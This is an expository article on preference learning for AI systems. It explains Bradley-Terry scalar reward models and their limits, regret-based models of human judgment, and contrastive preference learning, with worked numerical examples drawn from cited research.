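# Contrastive and distributional preference learning as alternatives to scalar reward models

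## Scalar reward models and what they leave out

Preference learning trains AI systems on people's choices. A person sees two answers to the same question, or two short clips of a robot at work, and picks the better one. Such choices are useful where nobody can write down a rule for what counts as good, such as when judging which of two explanations is clearer or which poem is better. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first compresses the choices into one number for each answer, called the scalar reward, and then trains the system to give answers with high rewards.

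Scoring each answer with a single number loses information, and two families of alternatives try to keep some of it. Contrastive methods train the system directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Distributional methods keep the reward model but have it predict a range of values for each answer. How much either family gains depends on what the single number leaves out.

### From a comparison to a number

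A record in a preference dataset has three parts: a prompt x, the response y⁺ that a person preferred, and the response y⁻ that they rejected. Annotators often supply more detail than this. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF describes an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude. Lambert adds that almost everyone reduces such grades to a chosen-or-rejected label before training.

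The step from labels to numbers rests on a statistical model that Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each response has a score r, and the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

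The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that A is preferred is 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so comparisons determine only the gaps between scores. The scores are therefore identifiable up to an added constant, which can differ between prompts.

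In practice the scores come from a neural network. Developers take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and put in a layer that outputs a single number, a procedure that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes. They usually read that number once, at the last token (the last fragment of text) of the response. Training then minimises the log loss over all recorded choices:

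loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, each person who chooses A adds 0.31 to the loss and each person who chooses B adds 1.31. Surprising choices therefore add more to the loss and change the scores more. If 73 people in 100 choose A, a gap of about 1 gives the lowest average loss, because a wider gap would reduce the loss from the 73 by less than it would increase the loss from the 27.

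The second stage trains the policy, which is the model that writes the responses, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability towards answers with high scores. Left alone, this process would drift towards strange text on which the reward model happens to err, so developers subtract a penalty for leaving the reference policy, the model as it stood before preference training:

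maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another by averaging log(π / π_ref) over the policy's own responses. If the policy has made a response ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the penalty for that response is 2.3 times β. The developer sets β to control how strongly to penalize such drift. The arbitrary constant in the scores doesn't change which policy is optimal, because it adds the same amount to every response to a prompt.

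This two-stage pipeline is still in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after pretraining, includes an RLHF stage with an off-the-shelf Bradley-Terry reward model. It acknowledges that the model's scores are "unbounded and noisy" and that a higher score does not always mean a better response. The developers added a length penalty. They kept instruction-following and agentic prompts out of this stage because the scores did not reliably reflect whether a response met complex constraints.

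### Behaviour that unfolds over time

When the system being trained is a robot or a game-playing program, people compare segments, which are short stretches of its behaviour. At each step the system is in a state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves it to a new state, and a reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to the step. The return of a whole course of behaviour is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. The partial return of a segment is the sum of the rewards within it. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues applied the Bradley-Terry formula to segments, replacing the scores of two responses with the partial returns of two segments.

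The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if the system follows a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the system takes action a first and then follows the policy. The advantage is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose a robot is at a junction where the best route to the left returns 10 and the best route to the right returns 7. Under the optimal policy, the junction has value 10, turning left has advantage 0 and turning right has advantage −3. Optimal advantages are never positive in this ordinary setting, because no action can beat the best one.

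A language model fits the same scheme in two ways. We can treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action, or treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Some of the theorems below depend on this choice.

### What the fit recovers when the formula is wrong

People's choices may not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, ask what the fitted scores mean when choices do not follow it. For each prompt and pair of responses, they define a preference probability as the share of comparisons between y and y′ that y won. These probabilities exist whether or not any scores underlie them. They prove that minimising the log loss is the same as finding the Bradley-Terry model nearest to the observed probabilities. The distance for each pair is the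 KL divergence between the observed and predicted probabilities, weighted by how often people compared the pair.

If some set of scores reproduces the probabilities exactly, fitting recovers it. Otherwise, fitting yields only the closest approximation, and more data of the same kind only make the estimate of that approximation more precise. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on two sets of synthetic preferences. One set followed the Bradley-Terry formula, and they altered the other to violate it without changing the nearest Bradley-Terry model. After 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores for both sets were close to the same target, but the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second.

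Their condition for an exact fit concerns the odds. For a given prompt, let N(y, y′) be the frequency of records in which y won and y′ lost. Exact scores exist if and only if there is a positive function h such that, for every pair that people compared,

N(y, y′) / N(y′, y) = h(y) / h(y′),

and the score is then log h. One way to satisfy this is to draw the winners and the losers independently, the winners from a source of good responses and the losers from a source of bad ones. The score of a response is then the log of how much more often it comes from the good source than from the bad. The converse is weaker. Where exact scores exist, some independent process would produce the same preference probabilities, though the actual data need not have come from one. There is a practical warning in this for developers who make the preferred response by editing the rejected one. Editing ties the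 two together, and the Bradley-Terry model may then be wrong for the data.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives a test that can be run by hand. It adds up the log odds of the comparisons around a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Scores can match the comparisons exactly only if every loop adds up to zero. In Xing's example, people choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. Every majority agrees with the ranking A, B, C, but the loop adds up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best fit gives B a score of 1.11, A 0.98 and C 0, so B comes first although most people prefer A to B. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fit ranks options by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count, and B wins 64% of its comparisons on average while A wins 60%.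 If the data contained A against B three times as often as either other pair, A would come first, so the learned ranking depends partly on which comparisons the developer collected.

### Three sources of limits

A remedy for one failure can leave another untouched, so it helps to ask three separate questions of any method.

What can its model express? A Bradley-Terry model has no setting that reproduces the three percentages in Xing's example. A richer model could.

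Xing also considers comparisons that people find hard. An even split between two responses may mean that they are about equally good, or that one is much worse in a way that few annotators notice, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. Xing proves that the choices alone are not enough to separate how good the responses are from how much attention people paid and which way they lean by default. Any set of true values fits the data perfectly under some pattern of default leanings. A larger model or more choices of the same kind would not help, but other evidence might, such as how long people took to decide.

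Some problems arise after the reward model is trained, when a policy is optimised against it. Lambert describes an "objective mismatch" in which developers train the reward model to classify preferences accurately but care about the quality of the final policy. Apart from the KL penalty, the standard objective also depends only on the average score, so it does not distinguish between a policy whose responses all score 5 and one whose responses score 10 half the time and 0 the other half.

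### Cycles, disagreement and judgments of decisions

A single score per response places all responses in one order. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no scores can reproduce those majorities. The restriction is severe in theory, since ten responses make 45 pairs, each with its own preference probability, and a Bradley-Terry model has only nine free parameters to fit them. Its effect looks modest in the data Xing examined, which were 15,001 decisive votes between 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. The part of the log odds that no scores can represent was 4.2% of the total, by squared size, against an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone. The excess is real but small, and it may result from pooling votes across many people and prompts.

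Pooling also hides how opinion is distributed. A 73% preference for A could mean that everybody leans mildly towards A, or that 73% of people firmly want A while 27% just as firmly want B. The Bradley-Terry gap is about 1 in both cases. A developer who knew which case held might, for instance, offer the two groups different responses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that a score fitted to many people's choices works like a hidden social welfare function (a rule for weighing some people's wishes against others') that nobody chose on purpose, rather than a neutral "human preference". The problem lies in both expression and data. One number cannot represent a spread of opinion, and if the dataset does not record who made each choice, the two populations produce identical records for this pair. The missing identity is an example of hidden context, meaning anything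 that affects the choice but is missing from the reward model's input.

When people compare segments of behaviour, they may also be judging something other than the reward collected in each. Suppose a car is rewarded for arriving at its destination. In one clip it starts a few metres away, wanders about and arrives. In another it starts far away and drives faultlessly, but the clip ends before it gets there. The first clip has the higher partial return, but many people asked which car drove better would pick the second, because they judge the decisions and not the outcome. Fitting partial returns to such choices produces a reward function that misrepresents what people were judging. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) mentions a related finding by James MacGlashan and colleagues that when people hand out rewards themselves, the amounts tend to depend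 on the learner's whole policy and not just on its current state. Fixing this may not require more than one number per step. The number could instead stand for an advantage, in which case the segment's score reflects its regret, the amount its actions lose compared with optimal ones.

### Goals that no step-by-step reward expresses

The use of scalar rewards rests on the reward hypothesis, a conjecture by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Whether it is true depends on what one means by a goal. If a goal is just one desired policy, with a definite action for each state, the hypothesis is trivially true, because the reward can be +1 when the system takes the desired action and −1 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider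 this definition of a goal too weak. In a complex environment training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly. If a goal includes such a ranking, or even a set of several acceptable policies, the hypothesis fails.

Abel and colleagues proved this for Markov rewards, which depend on the current step and not on the history. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of whole courses of behaviour. For each kind, they showed that some task in some environment has no Markov reward that expresses it. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. A simplified version shows why no Markov reward can express this task. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each, the turns don't affect where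 it goes next, and the aim is for the two turns to differ. The total reward for left-right plus the total for right-left contains the same four terms as the total for left-left plus the total for right-right, so the two good policies cannot both score above the two bad ones.

Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found some inexpressible sets under nearly every setting they tried. The share of inexpressible sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. The researchers also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known finite environment, or reports that none exists. What a reward can express depends on what the state records, so including the first turn in the description of the second state solves the two-room problem.

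Skalse and Abate looked at three classes of goal and found that Markov rewards express almost none of the goals in them.

Multi-objective problems have several rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety, and a rule for trading them off. A single reward can reproduce the rule's ranking of policies only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. This excludes rules that put safety strictly first, maximise one reward subject to a minimum level of the other, or maximise the lower of the two averages. To illustrate the last rule, suppose response A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and response B the reverse. A policy that gives each response half the time averages 0.5 on both rewards, so the rule ranks it above always giving A and always giving B. No single reward can reproduce that ranking, because the mixture's average reward can't exceed that of the better response.

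The second class is risk. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 or nothing with equal chance. The gamble has a higher expected return, 5.5, but a cautious designer might prefer the sure 5. Economists would model that caution by applying a curved function, such as the square root, to the total. With the square root, the sure option is worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. No Markov reward has returns that match the square root of the original ones across all possible courses of behaviour. More generally, if two Markov rewards rank all courses of behaviour alike, their returns differ only by a change of scale and a shift, at least when γ is 0.5 or more, as it almost always is in practice. The obstacle is again that the right choice depends on history. Under the same square-root rule, a system that has already earned 100 should take the gamble (10.27 against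 10.25), but a reward that depends only on the current step cannot reflect the earlier 100.

Skalse and Abate call the third class of goals modal, because these goals concern what is possible and not just what happens. Their example is the instruction that a robot should always be able to return to its starting point, even if it never does. In any one known environment, a designer can construct a suitable reward by listing the states with no way back and penalising them. But no single reward works in every environment, unless the goal did not really depend on the environment to begin with. Skalse and Abate argue that a reward for only the environment at hand is not enough, because listing those states takes detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is meant to do without.

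The result on risk does not apply when a language model writes a single response. It has an exception for environments shaped like a tree, where each state can arise in only one way and all the reward comes at the end. Writing a single response fits this exception because the state is the full text so far. A developer can therefore express caution about the final score by taking its square root, or any other suitable function of it. The result on several objectives has no such exception, and the example with responses A and B needed only one step. A scalar score for a whole response therefore cannot express a rule like "raise the worse of the two averages".

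Michael Bowling and colleagues later proved that a Markov reward can represent preferences over policies exactly when those preferences satisfy the four classical axioms of expected-utility theory plus a fifth about time, a theorem restated in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026). Lambert doubts that human feedback meets even the classical four, because people's preferences shift during labelling and depend on how the question is framed. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that without continuity, one of the four axioms, preferences can require a list of rewards in strict order of priority. Goals that a single reward cannot represent can still be pursued, and Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for strict priorities, constraints and risk.

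Abel and Ho compare ways to state goals and rate risk-sensitive goals as more expressive than Markov reward. They rate distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole distribution of future returns, as only as expressive as Markov reward, because averaging the distribution gives back the ordinary value. Predicting the distribution therefore widens the set of expressible goals only if training uses something other than the mean.

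## Judging behaviour by regret instead of reward

Developers who learn from people's choices between segments usually assume that people compare partial returns. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people compare regret instead.

### Two predictions for one pair

Their opening example is a task in which every move costs 1 until the agent reaches a goal. Two segments each last two moves, so both have a partial return of −2. One consists only of optimal moves and the other only of bad ones. Writing G for partial return, the two models are:

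partial return model: P(A preferred to B) = σ(G(A) − G(B))

regret model: P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

When actions have certain results, regret is the value of the starting state minus what the agent collected and what it can still collect:

regret(A) = V\*(start) − [G(A) + V\*(end)],

where V\* is the value of a state under the optimal policy. Suppose both segments start five moves from the goal, where V\* is −5. The good segment ends three moves away and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The bad one ends seven moves away and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The partial return model predicts that people will split evenly between the two. The regret model predicts that 98% will choose the good segment, since σ(4) = 0.98.

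This formula goes wrong when luck is involved. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0, or a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal chance. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the optimal choice. But the formula gives a regret of 10.5 if the gamble loses and −10.5 if it wins, although the decision was the same. Knox and colleagues therefore add back, at each step, the difference between how the action turned out and its expected value Q\*(s, a). This leaves

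regret(A) = sum over steps of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)],

which is the negated sum of the optimal advantages. Both gambles now have a regret of 0, and the safe option has a regret of 0.5.

### What unlimited choices would reveal

Knox and colleagues proved that fitting the regret model recovers a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, provided that people follow the model exactly and the dataset contains every possible pair of segments infinitely many times. Optimal segments have zero regret and all others have positive regret, so the top-ranked segments show which actions are optimal in each state. The theorem does not guarantee that the recovered reward ranks suboptimal policies correctly, which Skalse and Abate would also want.

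The partial return model has no such guarantee, and the researchers give three cases in which it fails.

One is when choices contain no noise, so that people always pick the segment with the higher partial return. They would then rank a winning gamble above the safe option and the safe option above a losing gamble, whether the prize was 11 or 9. Yet the gamble is optimal with a prize of 11 and a mistake with a prize of 9. (If choices are noisy in the way the logistic formula assumes, their frequencies reveal the size of the prize.)

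The model also fails when segments contain a single step. Discounting only affects later steps, so the choices carry no information about the discount factor, which can change the optimal policy.

The remaining case, tasks that can end at different times, causes the most trouble in practice. If we add a constant c to the reward for every step, the partial returns of two n-step segments both rise by nc, so the difference between them stays the same and so do the predicted choices. But the best behaviour may change. In the task above, adding 2 changes the reward for each move from −1 to +1, and the agent then does best by never reaching the goal. The regret model's predictions would change too, because moving towards the goal would now count as a mistake.

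### Choices in a delivery game

These results concern hypothetical people who follow a formula. To find out which formula describes real people better, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. A van gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the game. The van loses 1 for each move, or 2 on brick. Some cells hold a coin, which adds 1, or a roadblock, which subtracts 1. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job marketplace, learned these values in dollars, practised driving the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments.

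The researchers dropped 58 of the 143 participants for poor answers to a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring, at least once, a segment that hit a sheep over one that did not. This left 1,812 choices from 50 people. The filter could matter, because it removed nearly two-thirds of the participants and the regret model assumes that people recognise good behaviour.

Given the game's true rewards, the regret model predicted choices better than the partial return model. Its average log loss on held-out choices was 0.573, against 0.620 for partial return and 0.693 for a coin flip. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 56%, 54% and 50% for the recorded choices, so the advantage is modest in terms of probability.

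The researchers also fitted a more flexible model with separate weights for the value of the starting state, the partial return and the value of the final state. The regret model fixes these weights at −1, 1 and 1, and the partial return model at 0, 1 and 0. The best fit was −0.53, 1 and 0.94, with a loss of 0.548. People gave the value of the final state almost as much weight as the partial return, but gave the value of the starting state only about half the weight that the regret model predicts.

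The researchers then used the choices to learn reward functions and computed the best policy for each. With the full dataset, both models led to near-optimal driving. With about 18 to 90 choices, the regret model did so more often.

The full dataset includes pairs that the researchers added specifically to help the partial return model. With only the first 1,437 choices, that model's policy scored −12.7 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving 1, while the regret model's policy scored 0.999. Some of the added pairs include segments in which the game ended early. These segments contain fewer real moves, so they help determine the constant that the other comparisons leave open. Removing only the pairs with such segments brought the partial return model's score back down to −12.7.

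The regret model also has drawbacks. When the researchers generated artificial choices with one model and fitted the other, the mismatch hurt the regret model's performance more. It is also slower to fit. Regret depends on the optimal values, which depend on the reward being learned, so in principle the task has to be solved again whenever the estimated reward changes. The researchers avoided re-solving it by approximating the values from a library of ready-made policies. Contrastive preference learning, a later algorithm, avoids the problem by training a policy directly on the regret model.

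### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Both models add up one number per step, so the same software can fit either. Only the developer's assumption determines whether that number is interpreted as a reward or an advantage. If people choose by regret, what developers call a reward function is an estimate of the optimal advantage. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when developers use that estimate as a reward to train a policy, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

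If the estimate of the optimal advantage is perfect, mistaking it for a reward does not harm the final policy. Optimal advantages are never positive, so the highest possible total is 0, and only optimal actions achieve it. Training may even go faster, because a bad action is penalised immediately rather than many steps later. This training is unnecessary, though, since a policy that picks the action with the highest advantage in each state is already optimal.

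Real estimates have errors, and the open constant causes trouble here too. Suppose the best action in every state scores 0.1 instead of 0. A policy that picks the highest-scoring action still behaves well, but a policy that maximises the total can keep raising it by looping forever. If every score is slightly too low, the policy that maximises the total will hurry to end the task, even where carrying on would be better. Knox and colleagues compared the two ways of using the estimate in 1,080 simulated runs. Performance differed in 75 of them, and in 73 of those the sign of the best available loop's total correctly predicted which way did better. Adding segments that continue past the end of the task, at a reward of 0, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

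I expect this is a large part of why the partial return assumption has worked so well despite describing people poorly, and the researchers suggest the same. They also warn against trusting it, because an arbitrary bias towards or against ending a task often remains.

They interpret the fine-tuning of language models in the same way. Developers trained ChatGPT, Llama 2 and similar systems to maximise the score of each response by itself. In a conversation with several turns, this amounts to a discount factor of 0, which ignores everything after the current response. That is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a clarifying question, for example, may be worth little in itself but lead to a much better answer. If the score is an advantage, it already includes the response's effect on the rest of the conversation, so picking the highest-scoring response is right.

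The code is the same under both interpretations, so the success of these systems is not evidence for either. The distinction would matter if developers added up the scores over a whole conversation, because if those scores are advantages, the bias towards prolonging or ending the task could return.

### When people are wrong about what is optimal

The regret model requires people to recognise optimal behaviour, which is hard in tasks where they want an AI system because they can't work out the best action themselves. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) shows how a false belief can corrupt the learned reward. In its example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid. One segment moves left and receives a reward of −1, and the other moves right and receives −2. The person prefers the first because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving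 the grid on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure. A learner that knows the real layout and applies the regret model will infer a large reward on the left.

Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring a segment by its bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the person's possibly wrong estimate of the return that will follow. The learner fits the rewards and these estimates as separate functions, so the false belief about the grid ends up in the estimates. They prove that the fitted reward then expresses the person's goals, if some reward can express them and the person judges each segment by imagining how it would continue.

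This score gives the starting state zero weight. The weight of −0.53 from the delivery game is about halfway between zero and the regret model's −1, so the choices there don't clearly favour either model. When Knox and colleagues learned rewards with a similar model that ignored the starting state, the regret model did at least as well at every dataset size. However, their version used the true optimal values rather than people's possibly mistaken estimates.

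*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) requires people to know less. It assumes that a person can extrapolate the behaviour on the screen, and so will judge a segment by its rewards plus a rough estimate of the rewards the same policy would get next. The person can then prefer a robot moving towards its goal to one moving away, even if their average distance from the goal is the same, without knowing the best route.

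*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) points out that the optimal-advantage model treats all recorded behaviour as if the optimal policy had produced it. The learner can then wrongly attribute the effects of a poor policy to bad luck. The paper proposes measuring regret using the returns of the policy that actually produced the segment.

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applied this version of regret to language models. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an AI judge, its four-billion-parameter model had a length-adjusted win rate of 55%, against 33% for one trained with direct preference optimisation, a common contrastive method. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, a third method, KTO, beat the regret method by 63.9% to 60.1%. The results suggest that the objective is useful, but they provide little evidence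 about whether people judge text by regret, because the training comparisons were synthetic.

### Decisions, luck and risk

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people judge behaviour. When they showed people each segment's regret or partial return, people's choices fit the preference model based on that number more closely. Teaching people to work out the number themselves also succeeded in the delivery game, with ten people in each group. The training in partial return carried over to a new game with different rewards, but the training in regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, since people in the regret group reported more trouble concentrating.

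There was also less room for improvement. In the new game, the regret model fitted untrained people's choices better than the partial return model fitted the choices of people trained to use partial return. I find this more persuasive than the training results, although the groups were small.

The game involved no luck, so none of this shows whether people disregard it. The researchers then added tunnels that send the van to another tunnel at random, and varied the question they asked. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no statistically significant effect. They meant "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to direct attention to outcomes, but asking it moved choices significantly towards the regret model. With ten people per group, it remains unclear how much people discount luck or how a developer could get them to do so. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that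 developers might want people to judge both outcomes and decisions, since winning a lottery is a better outcome than losing even though buying the ticket was a mistake.

Even people who judge decisions may not weigh risks by their average result, although the regret model assumes they do. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with cumulative prospect theory, a model of choice under risk from behavioural economics. This model gives losses more weight than gains of the same size, 2.25 times as much in one of the paper's settings, and exaggerates small probabilities. With the paper's formula and an exponent of 0.61, a 1% chance counts as about 8%. The difference between the resulting values then goes through the usual logistic function.

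They tested this on simulated users choosing actions for a robot among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. When the users were risk-sensitive, a learner that accounted for risk sensitivity chose much better actions than one that assumed users went by averages. The simpler learner did better when users did go by averages. The researchers leave tests on people to future work.

A person who feels losses this strongly would refuse the earlier gamble, an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. A learner using the regret model would then wrongly conclude that the prize was worth less than 10 to that person.

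## Contrastive preference learning: training a policy without a reward model

Fitting a reward function to the regret model is slow, because the optimal values change whenever the estimated reward does. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by learning the policy directly. Its method, CPL, trains one network with one loss, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

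### From regret to a loss on the policy

CPL assumes that people compare segments by discounted regret. Let A\* be the optimal advantage, and let Σ₊ and Σ₋ be sums over the steps of the preferred and the rejected segment. Then

P(observed choice) = σ(Σ₊ γᵗ A\*(s, a) − Σ₋ γᵗ A\*(s, a)).

The next step changes what "optimal" means. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for unpredictability to the reward:

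maximise the average of Σ γᵗ [r(s, a) − α log π(a|s)].

The temperature α sets the size of the bonus. An action that the policy was certain to take earns no bonus, and an action that it took with probability 0.1 earns 2.3α. The best policy under this objective spreads its choices, giving each action a probability proportional to exp(Q\*(s, a)/α). Dividing by the sum of these terms makes the probabilities add up to 1. The value V\* of the state is α times the log of that same sum, so the division amounts to subtracting V\* in the exponent:

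π\*(a|s) = exp((Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s))/α) = exp(A\*(s, a)/α).

Taking logs gives the identity on which CPL rests, which Brian Ziebart published in 2010:

A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a|s).

At the junction, the best route to the left returns 10 and the best to the right returns 7. At temperature 1 the junction has a value of log(e¹⁰ + e⁷) = 10.05, slightly above 10 because of the bonus. The advantages are −0.05 and −3.05, and the optimal policy turns left 95% of the time. At temperature 3 it turns left only 73% of the time.

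Substituting the identity into the regret model removes every mention of reward, value or advantage:

P(observed choice) = σ(α [Σ₊ γᵗ log π\*(a|s) − Σ₋ γᵗ log π\*(a|s)]).

The optimal policy is unknown, but a developer can put a trainable policy π in its place and adjust it until the formula predicts people's choices. The CPL loss is the usual log loss for doing so:

loss = −log σ(α [Σ₊ γᵗ log π(a|s) − Σ₋ γᵗ log π(a|s)]).

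Under CPL's derivation, an optimal action usually has some regret, although it has none in the ordinary setting. If ten actions are equally good, the optimal policy gives each a probability of 10%, so each has an advantage of −2.3α. If only one action is good, its advantage is close to 0. CPL's model therefore predicts that people will prefer a faultless drive along a narrow lane to a faultless drive across an open field, whereas the original regret model predicts an even split. At a temperature of 0.1, the difference is 0.23 per step, or about 15 over 64 undiscounted steps, which makes the predicted choice almost certain. There is no obvious reason why people would choose this way, so the evidence for the regret model from the delivery game doesn't automatically apply to CPL.

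### Why the free constant disappears

Suppose two two-step segments pass through different states, with a temperature of 1 and no discounting. The policy gives the preferred segment's actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, whose logs add up to −1.2. It gives the rejected segment's actions probabilities of 0.3 and 0.37, whose logs add up to −2.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance of the observed choice is 73% and the loss is 0.313. Training reduces the loss by increasing this difference.

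This loss is a form of noise-contrastive estimation, which Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2010. The technique fits a model to data by training it to tell real examples from noise. CPL treats the preferred segment as the real example and the rejected segment as noise, and scores each by its discounted sum of log-probabilities. Hejna and colleagues also derive a version for rankings of several segments, which compares each segment with all those ranked below it. That version matches InfoNCE, a contrastive loss from representation learning, apart from an extra sum over ranks.

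Comparisons determine a reward model's scores only up to an added constant. Using log-probabilities as scores also removes this freedom, because probabilities must sum to 100%. If a policy takes one of two actions 95% of the time and the other 5%, adding 0.1 to both log-probabilities would give an impossible 105% and 5.5%. The true advantages in the maximum-entropy setting obey the same restriction, so normalisation picks the correct constant.

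Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy if people follow this regret model exactly and supply unlimited comparisons. When two segments differ only in their last action, matching how often people choose each one fixes the difference between the log-probabilities of those two actions. Doing this for every pair of actions in a state determines their log-probabilities up to a constant, and the requirement that probabilities sum to 1 determines the constant.

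### Actions that nobody compared

The theorem does not cover real datasets, which leave out most possible actions. If both sums in the worked example rise by 1, to −0.2 and −1.2, their difference is still 1 and the loss is still 0.313. Normalisation allows this because the extra probability can come from actions in neither segment. It also allows the policy to move probability away from everything in the dataset and towards actions that nobody has judged.

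Hejna and colleagues give an example with one state and three actions. People compare the first two actions and choose each equally often, but nobody compares the third. A policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 minimises the loss, but so does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. If the first action had won every comparison, no finite difference between the two actions' log-probabilities would minimise the loss, and the implied advantage of the second action would fall without limit.

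The danger is easier to see with continuous actions, such as the speed of a motor. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) reports that CPL's code computes the log-probability of an action as minus the squared distance between that action and the one the policy proposes. Suppose the preferred speed is 1, the rejected speed is 0 and the policy proposes m. The difference in scores is m² − (m − 1)² = 2m − 1, which grows with m without limit. The loss is therefore lower at a speed of 10 than at a speed of 1, although the person only said that 1 was better than 0.

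To discourage this, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's sum by a weight λ between 0 and 1, an idea they adapted from earlier work by Gaon An and colleagues:

loss = −log σ(α [Σ₊ γᵗ log π(a|s) − λ Σ₋ γᵗ log π(a|s)]).

With λ = 0.5, the first pair of sums in the worked example gives −1.2 + 1.1 = −0.1 and a loss of 0.744. After both sums rise by 1, they give −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4 and the loss falls to 0.513. Raising the probability of everything in the dataset now lowers the loss, because the gain on the preferred segment counts in full and the gain on the rejected one counts half. The two policies with three actions no longer tie, since the average loss is 0.88 for the policy that ignores the unseen action and 1.43 for the policy that favours it. In the motor example, the loss is now lowest at a speed of 2, so the policy still overshoots the preferred speed, but its speed no longer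 increases without limit.

The theorem about unlimited data applies only to the loss without the weight. If a state has two actions and people choose the first 73% of the time, the original loss at temperature 1 leads to a policy that takes it 73% of the time. With λ = 0.5, the best fit is about 75% however much data there is, which is a small error to accept for protection against unseen actions.

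Hejna and colleagues tried two other safeguards. One adds a term for imitating the recorded actions. The other replaces log π with log(π/π_ref), where π_ref is a reference policy trained by imitation. When every segment is a single action taken from the same state, this version reduces to direct preference optimisation, which the next section covers. The weight λ worked best in their experiments, but most later robotics work has used the version with a reference policy.

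### Tests with simulated robots

The main experiments used six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does things like opening a drawer, pressing a button or picking an object out of a bin. For each task, Hejna and colleagues trained a policy until it succeeded about half the time, recorded 2,500 attempts, and cut 64-step segments from them. To label preferences between segments, they calculated each segment's regret using value estimates from an oracle, a separate policy trained to 100% success.

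The contrastive preference learning experiments used two kinds of dataset. The sparse one had 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons, with each segment appearing once. The dense one had only 2,500 segments but included every possible pair, about 3.1 million comparisons. People could realistically provide that many only by ranking the segments.

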